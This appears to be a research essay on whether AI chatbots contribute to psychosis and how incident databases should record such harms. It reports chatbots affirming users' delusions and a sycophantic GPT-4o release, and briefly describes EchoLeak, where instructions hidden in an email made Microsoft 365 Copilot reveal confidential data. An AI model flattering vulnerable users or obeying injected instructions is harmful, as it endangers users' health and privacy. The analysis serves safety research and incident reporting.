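The phrase "clinically validated" in the title is a little generous. When 27 clinicians rated sample exchanges, the correlation between two clinicians was only 0.41, and between a clinician and the automated judge it was 0.49. The judge agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but clinicians often disagreed. OpenAI found similar disagreement among its experts, who agreed on 71% to 77% of ratings. Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings and employs one of the lead researchers, and its Copilot chatbot was not among the nine studied.

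Like many such tests, SIM-VAIL tested chatbots through the programming interface, without the memory and other features of the consumer products. Shen and colleagues used the actual ChatGPT website, so their test, though much shorter, is the better guide to what ChatGPT users saw in August 2025.

### Trials and surveys of real users

A randomised trial can test whether chatbot use changes people's health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

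This result is mildly reassuring about ordinary use over a few weeks, but it has almost no bearing on psychosis, which is far too rare for a trial of this size to detect a change. Researchers would need to follow about 88,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the usual rate of first episodes.

A more practical trial would enrol people who are already at risk and measure something that changes sooner, such as hours of sleep or how firmly a patient holds a delusion. Researchers could avoid pushing anyone towards a chatbot by taking patients who already use one and randomly offering half of them help in cutting down, or a version that flatters them less. According to Petrova, Østergaard has also called for controlled experiments on how a chatbot's behaviour affects symptoms.

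Surveys are easier to run but don't show whether chatbot use or illness came first. In one survey described in The Savvy Gamer's *Is AI causing psychosis?*, people at elevated risk of psychosis were more likely than others to seek emotional support from AI, and between 13.3% and 30.7% of them reported various delusion-related interactions with it. These people might have turned to chatbots because they were already unwell.

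*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers 185 reports from a survey of people who report harm. The researchers suspected a new mental illness in 44.9% and a flare-up of an old one in only 11.4%, whereas Vanderbilt's raters, working from hospital records, saw the chatbot as an amplifier far more often than as a catalyst. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a "new" illness is one that nobody had diagnosed before, and most of the Vanderbilt patients were also new by that standard. A new illness doesn't show that the chatbot started it, though people who answer a survey about chatbot harm are likely to think that it did.

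Reviews can't make up for the lack of trials. In *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports on a review in *JMIR Mental Health* that links emotional relationships with chatbots to "severe negative outcomes". Her headline includes the claim that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm, but the review draws on existing research and so has the same weaknesses.

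### Linking patients' logs to their medical records

Few sources contain both a patient's chatbot conversations and their medical history. In January 2026, UCSF announced a study with Stanford that would combine the two. By the autumn, the researchers were inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatric clinics to send in their chat logs, Sarma told UCSF Magazine. He gave no results.

The design should correct several faults in the earlier evidence. The clinics can count how many patients they invite and how many agree. Doctors' notes give dates that don't depend on the user's memory. Patients whose chats are uneventful can also take part, so the researchers can check whether a chatbot flatters people who stay well as much as those who relapse.

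Linked records could also reveal harm that neither source shows alone. Sarma describes a colleague's patient who worries about her health and asks ChatGPT about the same ache 20 times a day. Each time, ChatGPT sensibly replies that the pain sounds normal and that she should call a doctor if certain symptoms appear. A reviewer checking the replies one by one would find nothing wrong, although the repeated reassurance may be feeding her anxiety.

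The study is mainly meant to find markers of illness in the logs, such as changes in a person's word choice or how much they write. López González reports that companies might use these markers to restrict access or to alert a child's parents. A marker can be useful for that even if it doesn't show what caused the illness. If patients write more at night in the week before a manic episode, the writing could be an early symptom, like the showers that Sarma's other patient takes. The researchers could get better evidence about cause by comparing each patient's bad weeks with their good ones, but a growing mania would still affect both the chats and the notes. People who agree to hand over their logs may also differ from those who refuse, and paranoid patients seem especially likely to refuse.

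### Which early claims held up

The claim that chatbots support psychotic ideas has held up best. Shen and colleagues observed this behavior using matched prompts and blinded raters, and SIM-VAIL elicited it from several companies' models. The size of the problem varies too much between models to generalize about chatbots as a whole, and both tests used models from 2025 or earlier.

The claim that chatbots drive healthy people mad has narrowed. Vanderbilt's raters put only three patients in that category, and any of the three may have had early symptoms that nobody noticed. Chatbots now seem more often to worsen an illness that has already begun, though the evidence for this is still the judgement of clinicians and raters. The hospital counts don't support talk of an epidemic, but they miss too many cases to rule out a fairly common problem.

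None of these studies tested whether chatbots cause more people to become psychotic or die by suicide, or whether newer models' better replies have improved users' health. They also don't establish whether a chatbot's advice makes patients refuse medication, as Shah and Morrin's patient said it did. That last question should be the easiest to answer, because researchers could compare the dates in patients' chat logs with pharmacy refill dates.

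## What an incident database should require

Anyone who runs a database of chatbot harms has to decide how much evidence to require for each report. Accepting reports with little evidence helps identify new harms early, but it also lets in mistakes, many of which a stricter standard would exclude. That stricter standard would also exclude many true reports, because few people who become ill while using a chatbot have a full export of their chats and a doctor who writes up the case.

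### A low bar or a high bar

The main argument for requiring little evidence is that the first reports of a new harm usually contain little. When a father told Lenz that he suspected thalidomide, he was relying on little more than something he had read about nerve damage. Evidence about chatbots can also disappear within weeks, so an early report gives someone the chance to save it.

McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) report in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that, two years after the AI Incident Database (AIID) launched, its strict criteria had left a backlog of reports that did not qualify. At least nine were about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, which the editors were holding until they knew of a case of misidentification. McGregor and colleagues proposed a lower category, the "issue", for harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. They add that if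 governments penalise companies for hiding incidents, this category lets a company disclose a problem first and settle its classification later.

The main argument for strict requirements is that readers treat an entry as a finding. The OECD monitor's entry on the Danish hospital study, for example, attributed suicides to chatbots, but the study did not report those suicides. A false record can also frighten people away from a useful product, as the varenicline warnings did. Low standards also waste effort, and McGregor and colleagues expect editors to fall behind if they have to process every event by hand. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

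These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because accepting a report and believing it are separate decisions. Drug regulators require little evidence to accept a report but much more to conclude that the drug caused the harm.

### The four elements of a drug report

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in the European Union in March 2026, sets out the minimum for a valid report:

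- an identifiable patient
- an identifiable reporter
- a suspected product
- an adverse event, meaning any unfavourable medical occurrence, whether or not the product caused it

"Identifiable" means only that there is enough information to show that a real person exists. The patient's sex or age group is enough, and the reporter can remain anonymous. A username alone is not enough. A statement such as "twenty patients experienced" a side effect does not qualify until someone can connect the event to particular patients. Under this rule, OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania would add no cases to the database.

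The reporter does not have to show that the drug caused the event. An unsolicited report counts as a suspicion that it did, even if the reporter says nothing about the cause. Reports prompted by publicity also count, as do events a company learns about from the news or a lawsuit, if they meet the other requirements. If an event is both serious and unexpected, the company normally has 15 days to tell the regulator.

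Drug companies ask the harder questions during follow-up, starting with the serious and unexpected cases. The European Medicines Agency encourages them to send the reporter a targeted questionnaire. Reviewers then check whether evidence supports the diagnosis, whether anyone considered other causes, and how the timing fits. They have to keep the reporter's own words and label the company's opinion as such. The agency's guideline does not prescribe a scale for grading how likely it is that the drug caused the harm, so assessors use an existing method, such as the WHO-UMC categories.

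The four elements suit a report of psychosis, but they leave out a chatbot's bad conduct when it harms nobody. If a chatbot encourages a man's violent threats and he never acts on them, there may be no adverse event to report. Some drug safety regulators set a partial precedent by requiring reports of medication errors that someone caught in time, even without an identifiable patient. A chatbot database could likewise count a dangerous reply as a reportable event even if no harm followed.

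### The AI Incident Database's rules

Atherton and McGregor published the second version of their guide for the AIID's editors on 1 October 2026. An editor first enters a source, such as a news article, and then creates or updates the incident it describes. To qualify, an incident needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped to cause it, a harm or near miss, and at least one source that supports the essentials. The database records allegations without ruling on them. A false or offensive chatbot reply is not enough without something more, such as a user who relied on it, repeated harmful exchanges or psychological injury.

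Atherton and McGregor rank the sources on which an editor can base a new record:

1. A public document that directly establishes the event, such as a regulator's notice or a court filing.
2. An independent report with clear sourcing.
3. A specialised or local source with facts that are not available elsewhere.
4. A first-hand social media post, if it is the only direct evidence and someone can preserve or corroborate it.

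They advise against screenshots "with no recoverable provenance", but a screenshot is often all a user has at first. A shared link or an export would provide the missing provenance in many cases.

This ranking works better for a car crash than for a delusion. A legal complaint is a public document, but it gives one side's account of what the chatbot did. The *New York Times* reporters had Allan Brooks's full chat export, so they were in a better position to describe his conversation than most people who write complaints. Yet their article would rank second, and a paywall would count against it. Atherton and McGregor partly address this by telling editors to consider who wrote each source and what interest they have in the event.

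Their rules on wording are sensible. Editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly" for contested claims, state a court's formal finding directly, and keep "alleged" after a settlement in which nobody admitted fault. A description is usually about 500 characters, or some 80 words, so it would be hard to fit in Ms. A's two episodes, her medicines and her lost sleep.

The record has no proper place for several facts that matter most in a chatbot case:

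| Information | Where it could go in an AIID record |
|---|---|
| Model version | No separate field; editors can name the model under "implicated systems" |
| Chat log | No field; an editor could attach a published log as a source |
| Confirmation that the harm happened | No field; words such as "reportedly" have to convey the doubt |
| Causality grade | No field; an optional editor's note could mention a dispute |

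The missing version is a particular weakness, because Atherton and McGregor themselves warn researchers that a product can change substantially while keeping its name.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that the database's core editing method does not explicitly address uncertainty. An optional classification scheme lets annotators mark the technical cause of a failure as "known" or "potential" and give their reasons. At the time of the paper, it covered 188 of more than 750 incidents. The scheme describes why the AI system failed, but not whether the failure harmed anyone. Adding a similar label for the harm would be a small change.

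### The but-for test and Ms. A

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to decide whether AI was involved by asking a "but-for" question: would this specific harm probably have happened "in substantially the same way" without the AI system? If so, it is not an AI incident. The system does not have to be the only or main cause.

The question is easy to answer when a lawyer files a document full of court cases that a chatbot invented. It is much harder with Ms. A, who was taking a stimulant and had lost a lot of sleep before she became psychotic. Suppose, for simplicity, that only ChatGPT and the stimulant mattered. There are four ways in which they could have caused her illness:

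| What was enough to make her psychotic | Does ChatGPT pass the test? | Does the stimulant pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The stimulant alone, but not ChatGPT alone | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT alone, but not the stimulant alone | Yes | No |
| Only the two together | Yes | Yes |
| Either one alone | No | No |

The last row gives an absurd result. Each of the two was enough to make her ill, but neither counts as a cause because the other would have made her ill anyway. Lawyers call this overdetermination, and courts sometimes use a different test to avoid that result.

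Nobody knows which row describes Ms. A. Paeth and colleagues accept that the answer to a question of this kind can be unattainable.

Whether Ms. A's case meets the rule also depends on how the editor describes the harm. If the harm is a psychotic episode, it might well have happened without ChatGPT. If the harm is her belief that she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT, it could hardly have happened in the same way without it, and the case easily qualifies. But almost any delusion about a chatbot the patient had used would then qualify too, even if the chatbot only shaped the content of an illness that was already there. Two careful editors could therefore apply the same rule to the same facts and disagree about whether Ms. A's case belongs in the database.

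The drug guideline's standard, a "reasonable possibility" that the product caused the event, would be a better test for admitting a case to the database. Ms. A's case clearly meets it. Assessors could ask the but-for question later, when they have more evidence and can answer "unknown".

### The OECD's common form

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out a form that the OECD hopes countries will share. They collected 88 possible items from four existing systems, including the AIID and a portal for product recalls, and reduced them to 29. Seven are compulsory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who submitted the report, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

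On the OECD form, the AI system's name and version, the date, and the people affected are all optional. The form is far longer than the minimum required for a drug report, yet someone could complete its compulsory fields without identifying the product or the person harmed. Most people would name the chatbot in the description, but researchers cannot reliably sort reports by product if the name appears only in free text.

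The form's question about cause improves on the but-for test by letting people choose "contributing factor", which Perset and colleagues define as a supportive or secondary role. But the question is compulsory and has no "unknown" option. A mother who has just found her son's chats would have to choose a causal role or explain her doubts under "other".

One optional item on the form is for steps to reproduce the incident. These are useful for a faulty image classifier, but a chatbot may answer differently the next time even if the log is genuine. Perset and colleagues expect other organisations to adapt the form and make more items compulsory. A chatbot database could make the items on the product, the person and the approximate date compulsory.

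### Asking for activity logs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that public information is rarely enough to explain why an AI system went wrong. The paper is about agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as buying things or writing software, but much of its proposal also applies to chatbots.

One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could hide instructions in an email that made Copilot reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public notices did not explain why Copilot had followed the instructions. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's outputs and a record of how Microsoft had changed its defences.

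Ezell and colleagues divide such information into what a report should contain and what the company should keep in case an investigator asks for it:

| | In the report | Kept by the company |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | A redacted copy, or the parts that are not sensitive | All inputs and outputs, including the system prompt and the model's written reasoning, with times |
| System | Exact version, and settings such as temperature | Training details and a log of changes; in serious cases, access to the model itself |
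| Tools | Name, version and what the tool can do | What the tool did, what it returned and what it had stored about the user |

For a chatbot, the most important stored information would be the memories that it drew on for a reply.

An update to GPT-4o shows why a report needs to identify the exact version of the model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version that it later described as sycophantic. A chat log labelled "GPT-4o" does not show whether the user was talking to that version, but an investigator could find out from the date of the chat and OpenAI's record of changes.

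The main objection to storing chat logs for longer is privacy. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic normally kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. They suggest longer storage where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. For chatbots, this would mean keeping people's most intimate conversations the longest, including those of the many users who never come to harm. Extending storage only after someone reports a problem would be less intrusive but would lose some evidence.

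### Which laws compel a report

Companies have to report some AI incidents by law, but few of these laws cover a chatbot that harms one user.

| Law | Who has to report | What they report | Does it cover harm to one chatbot user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Possibly, after a death or serious harm to health |
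| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents | Rarely, since a general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system |
| California's SB 53 | A few developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A few developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No |
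| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Yearly figures on referrals to crisis services | Only as part of a total |

Article 55 comes closest to covering a case like Ms. A's, and it probably applies to the models behind the best-known chatbots. But an incident must have led to the harm, directly or indirectly, so a company that believes a user would have become ill anyway could decide it has nothing to report. Mengesha and colleagues also criticise the definition of a serious incident for leaving out many harms that most people would call serious. The reports go to the EU's AI Office, which has no duty to publish them.

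Article 73 will matter even less for now. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

SB 243 is the only one of these laws written with emotional harm from chatbots in mind. As passed in 2025, it requires operators to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The referral counts could easily mislead because they leave out what else the chatbot said. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If the law had applied and each of those messages had counted as a referral, the total would have included them but not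 the replies that his parents complain about.

CSET recommends combining compulsory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. It also wants an independent board to investigate the most important cases, as happens in transport. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, also discusses pairing a threshold for compulsory reports with voluntary channels. A reasonable threshold for chatbots would require a company to report any death or hospital admission it learns about that its product could plausibly have contributed to, even if the company disputes the cause.

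### A form in three stages

The form below is an original proposal that no database or regulator uses. It combines the drug rules, the AIID and OECD forms and the idea of collecting activity logs. It has three stages, so that reporting is easy and the labor-intensive work goes to the cases that most need it.

Anyone could complete the intake stage in about ten minutes. Only the first four fields would be compulsory.

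| Intake field | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Person: an age group or other sign that this is a real person | Keeps out vague claims about "many users" | Some loss of privacy |
| Reporter: private contact details and relation to the person | Makes follow-up possible | Puts off people who fear exposure |
| Product: the chatbot, and the model if known | Lets researchers compare products | Users may name the wrong model |
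| Event: the harm, the chatbot's reply or both, in the reporter's words | Captures dangerous replies even if nobody came to harm | Lets in some trivial complaints |
| Approximate date | Helps to identify the version and find duplicates | Memory may be wrong |
| Log: whether one exists, and in what form | Prompts the user to save it | Rereading it may be distressing |
| Other places where the reporter has told the story | Helps to find duplicates | Almost none |

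Staff would complete the investigation stage for serious cases and for harms that nobody had reported before.

| Investigation field | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full export, with standing instructions and saved memories | Shows what led up to a reply | Reveals other people's private lives |
| Exact version and system prompt | Shows whether a fault belongs to one release | Needs the company's help |
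| Confirmation of the outcome, such as a doctor's letter | Separates a diagnosis from a user's own description | Needs consent and a doctor's time |
| Dates of symptoms from outside the chat | Helps to show whether the illness came first | Relatives have to search old messages |
| Sleep, drugs, medicines and psychiatric history | Lets assessors consider other causes | Intrusive questions |
| Hours of use, and what happened after stopping or returning | Serves as a rough test of dose, dechallenge and rechallenge | Few people keep such records |

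At the assessment stage, at least two trained people would judge the case separately.

| Assessment field | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the log is genuine and complete | Stops a cropped screenshot from counting as much as an export | Needs technical skill |
| Conduct: what the chatbot did wrong, and by what standard | Assessors can often settle this when the cause is unclear | Experts disagree about the right standard |
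| Causality: a WHO-UMC category for each suspected cause and each harm | Replaces "linked to" with a judgement that others can challenge | Takes the most time, and often ends in "possible" |
| The assessors' reasons, disagreements and the date | Lets others check and update the result | Gives lawyers material to use against the assessors |

The stages matter because they reduce the number of staff a database needs. Suppose a database receives 1,000 reports a year, and each takes ten minutes at intake and ten hours to investigate and assess. Investigating them all would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff. Investigating only the most serious and unusual tenth would take 1,000 hours, plus 167 for intake of all 1,000 reports, which one person could do in a year.

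However, the investigated cases would not be typical of the rest. The staff could reduce this problem by also investigating 20 of the other reports, chosen at random. This would take another 200 hours and give a rough idea of how many ordinary reports hold up.

### What Ms. A's record would lack

Ms. A's case is better documented than most, but a record based on the published account would still have several gaps.

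| Field | What the record could contain |
|---|---|
| Person | A woman aged 26 |
| Reporter | Pierre and colleagues |
| Product | ChatGPT, first with GPT-4o and later with GPT-5 |
| Event | Two psychotic episodes; encouraging replies before the first |
| Date | The order of events and the time between them |
| Log | Excerpts from before the first admission; none from before the second |
| Standing instructions and saved memories | Blank |
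| Exact version and system prompt | Blank |
| Confirmation of the outcome | Two hospital stays; unspecified psychosis, with bipolar disorder still to be ruled out |
| Dates of symptoms from outside the chat | Mostly blank |
| Other causes | A stimulant, an antidepressant, lost sleep and a possible mood disorder |
| Hours of use | Blank |
| After stopping and returning | Recovery, then relapse, but her medicines and sleep changed too |
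| Confidence in the log | No grade, because excerpts cannot show that a log is complete |
| Conduct | Warnings mixed with encouragement before the first episode; unclear before the second |
| Causality | "Possible" for ChatGPT and for the stimulant |

Her case easily meets the four-element minimum, so it would enter the database on the first day. With her permission, her doctors could have filled several of the gaps. An export of her chats would probably have included her instructions, and its message times would have roughly shown her hours of use. Friends might have had texts that showed when her thinking began to change. Only OpenAI could have supplied the exact model version and the system prompt.

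Filling the gaps would improve the conduct field more than the causality field. The messages from before her second admission would show whether she really relapsed with little encouragement from ChatGPT. But even a complete log could not separate the effects of the chatbot, the stimulant and the lost sleep, so "possible" might still be the right causality grade.

### Storing logs

A database should not publish full logs, and it does not always need to hold them. For a death or a hospital admission, it could keep a sealed copy that only a few named people can open, and publish a summary with excerpts that the user or family has approved. For other cases, the user could keep the export while the database stores only its hash. In a later dispute, a matching hash would show that the file had not changed since the report. The hash does not reveal the conversation, but it is useless if the user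 loses the file.

A drawback of sealed storage is that outsiders have to trust the few people who have seen the evidence. Ezell and colleagues suggest publishing part of the data or reporting regularly on trends. The database's operators should also tell users that they can't guarantee secrecy, because a court could order them to hand over a log.

An incident database must have permission specifically to store chat logs. A patient who agrees to a case report in a medical journal has not agreed to let a database keep every message she sent.

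### Finding duplicates

Drug regulators can link duplicate reports of one reaction by case number once they have spotted them, according to the European Medicines Agency. Chatbot cases offer a better way to match reports, because services such as ChatGPT give each conversation an ID. According to Ezell and colleagues, people who send feedback to OpenAI can include this ID so that the company can find the log. A husband and wife who report the same chats would supply the same ID even if they describe events differently. Comparing hashes of exported chats would not work as well, because two exports of one account will differ if the user sends even one message between them. Without the ID, staff would have to compare ages, dates and places.

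McGregor and colleagues introduced the "variant" so that editors don't have to write a new record each time a system fails in the same way. A variant must share the original incident's causes, type of harm and AI system. This is a poor fit for similar cases of psychosis in different people, because nobody can tell whether two patients became ill for the same reasons. Atherton and McGregor recommend a looser "related incident" link when the mechanism differs or the system is unknown, and that link would be safer for these cases too.

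### Correcting a record

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to correct mistakes openly and to revise a record when later reporting undermines it. If the evidence no longer supports any role for AI, editors may have to remove the record from the incident collection. A withdrawn chatbot case should still have a page that explains what changed, because journalists and researchers may already have cited it, and anyone who downloaded the database earlier will have the old version.

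Many corrections to psychiatric cases will come from later changes in the patient's condition or diagnosis rather than from new journalism. Aquilina's 13-year-old patient, for example, was later diagnosed with bipolar disorder. Staff could contact whoever reported each serious case after a year and ask about new diagnoses, relapses and further chatbot use.

An incident database should let companies reply to a record, but in a separate field. Drug regulators already keep the reporter's account apart from the company's evaluation. If OpenAI argued that a user had asked for a fictional story, readers could compare its explanation with the user's account and the chat excerpts.

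### What only the company can supply

Users never see some of the most useful evidence. Only the company can say for certain which exact version and system prompt were used for a reply, and which memories the software retrieved. It may also hold temporary or recently deleted chats, and a record of what its staff did about any safety alerts. Paeth and colleagues caution that mandatory reporting would not fill every gap, because a company's logs may be incomplete or lost.

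The easiest improvement would be for the database to ask the company, with the user's consent, to keep the relevant records when someone reports a serious harm. The company would not have to hand anything over at that stage. But it would have little reason to agree, since the records might later help the user to sue, and a private database cannot force it to. A regulator or an investigation board with legal powers could, although Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical skill to analyse what they receive.

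Companies also have the best figures on exposure. OpenAI could count how many people talked to the April 2025 version of GPT-4o for several hours a day, and how many of them later moved to another model. Without such figures, researchers could not calculate a rate of harm even from a thousand carefully investigated reports.
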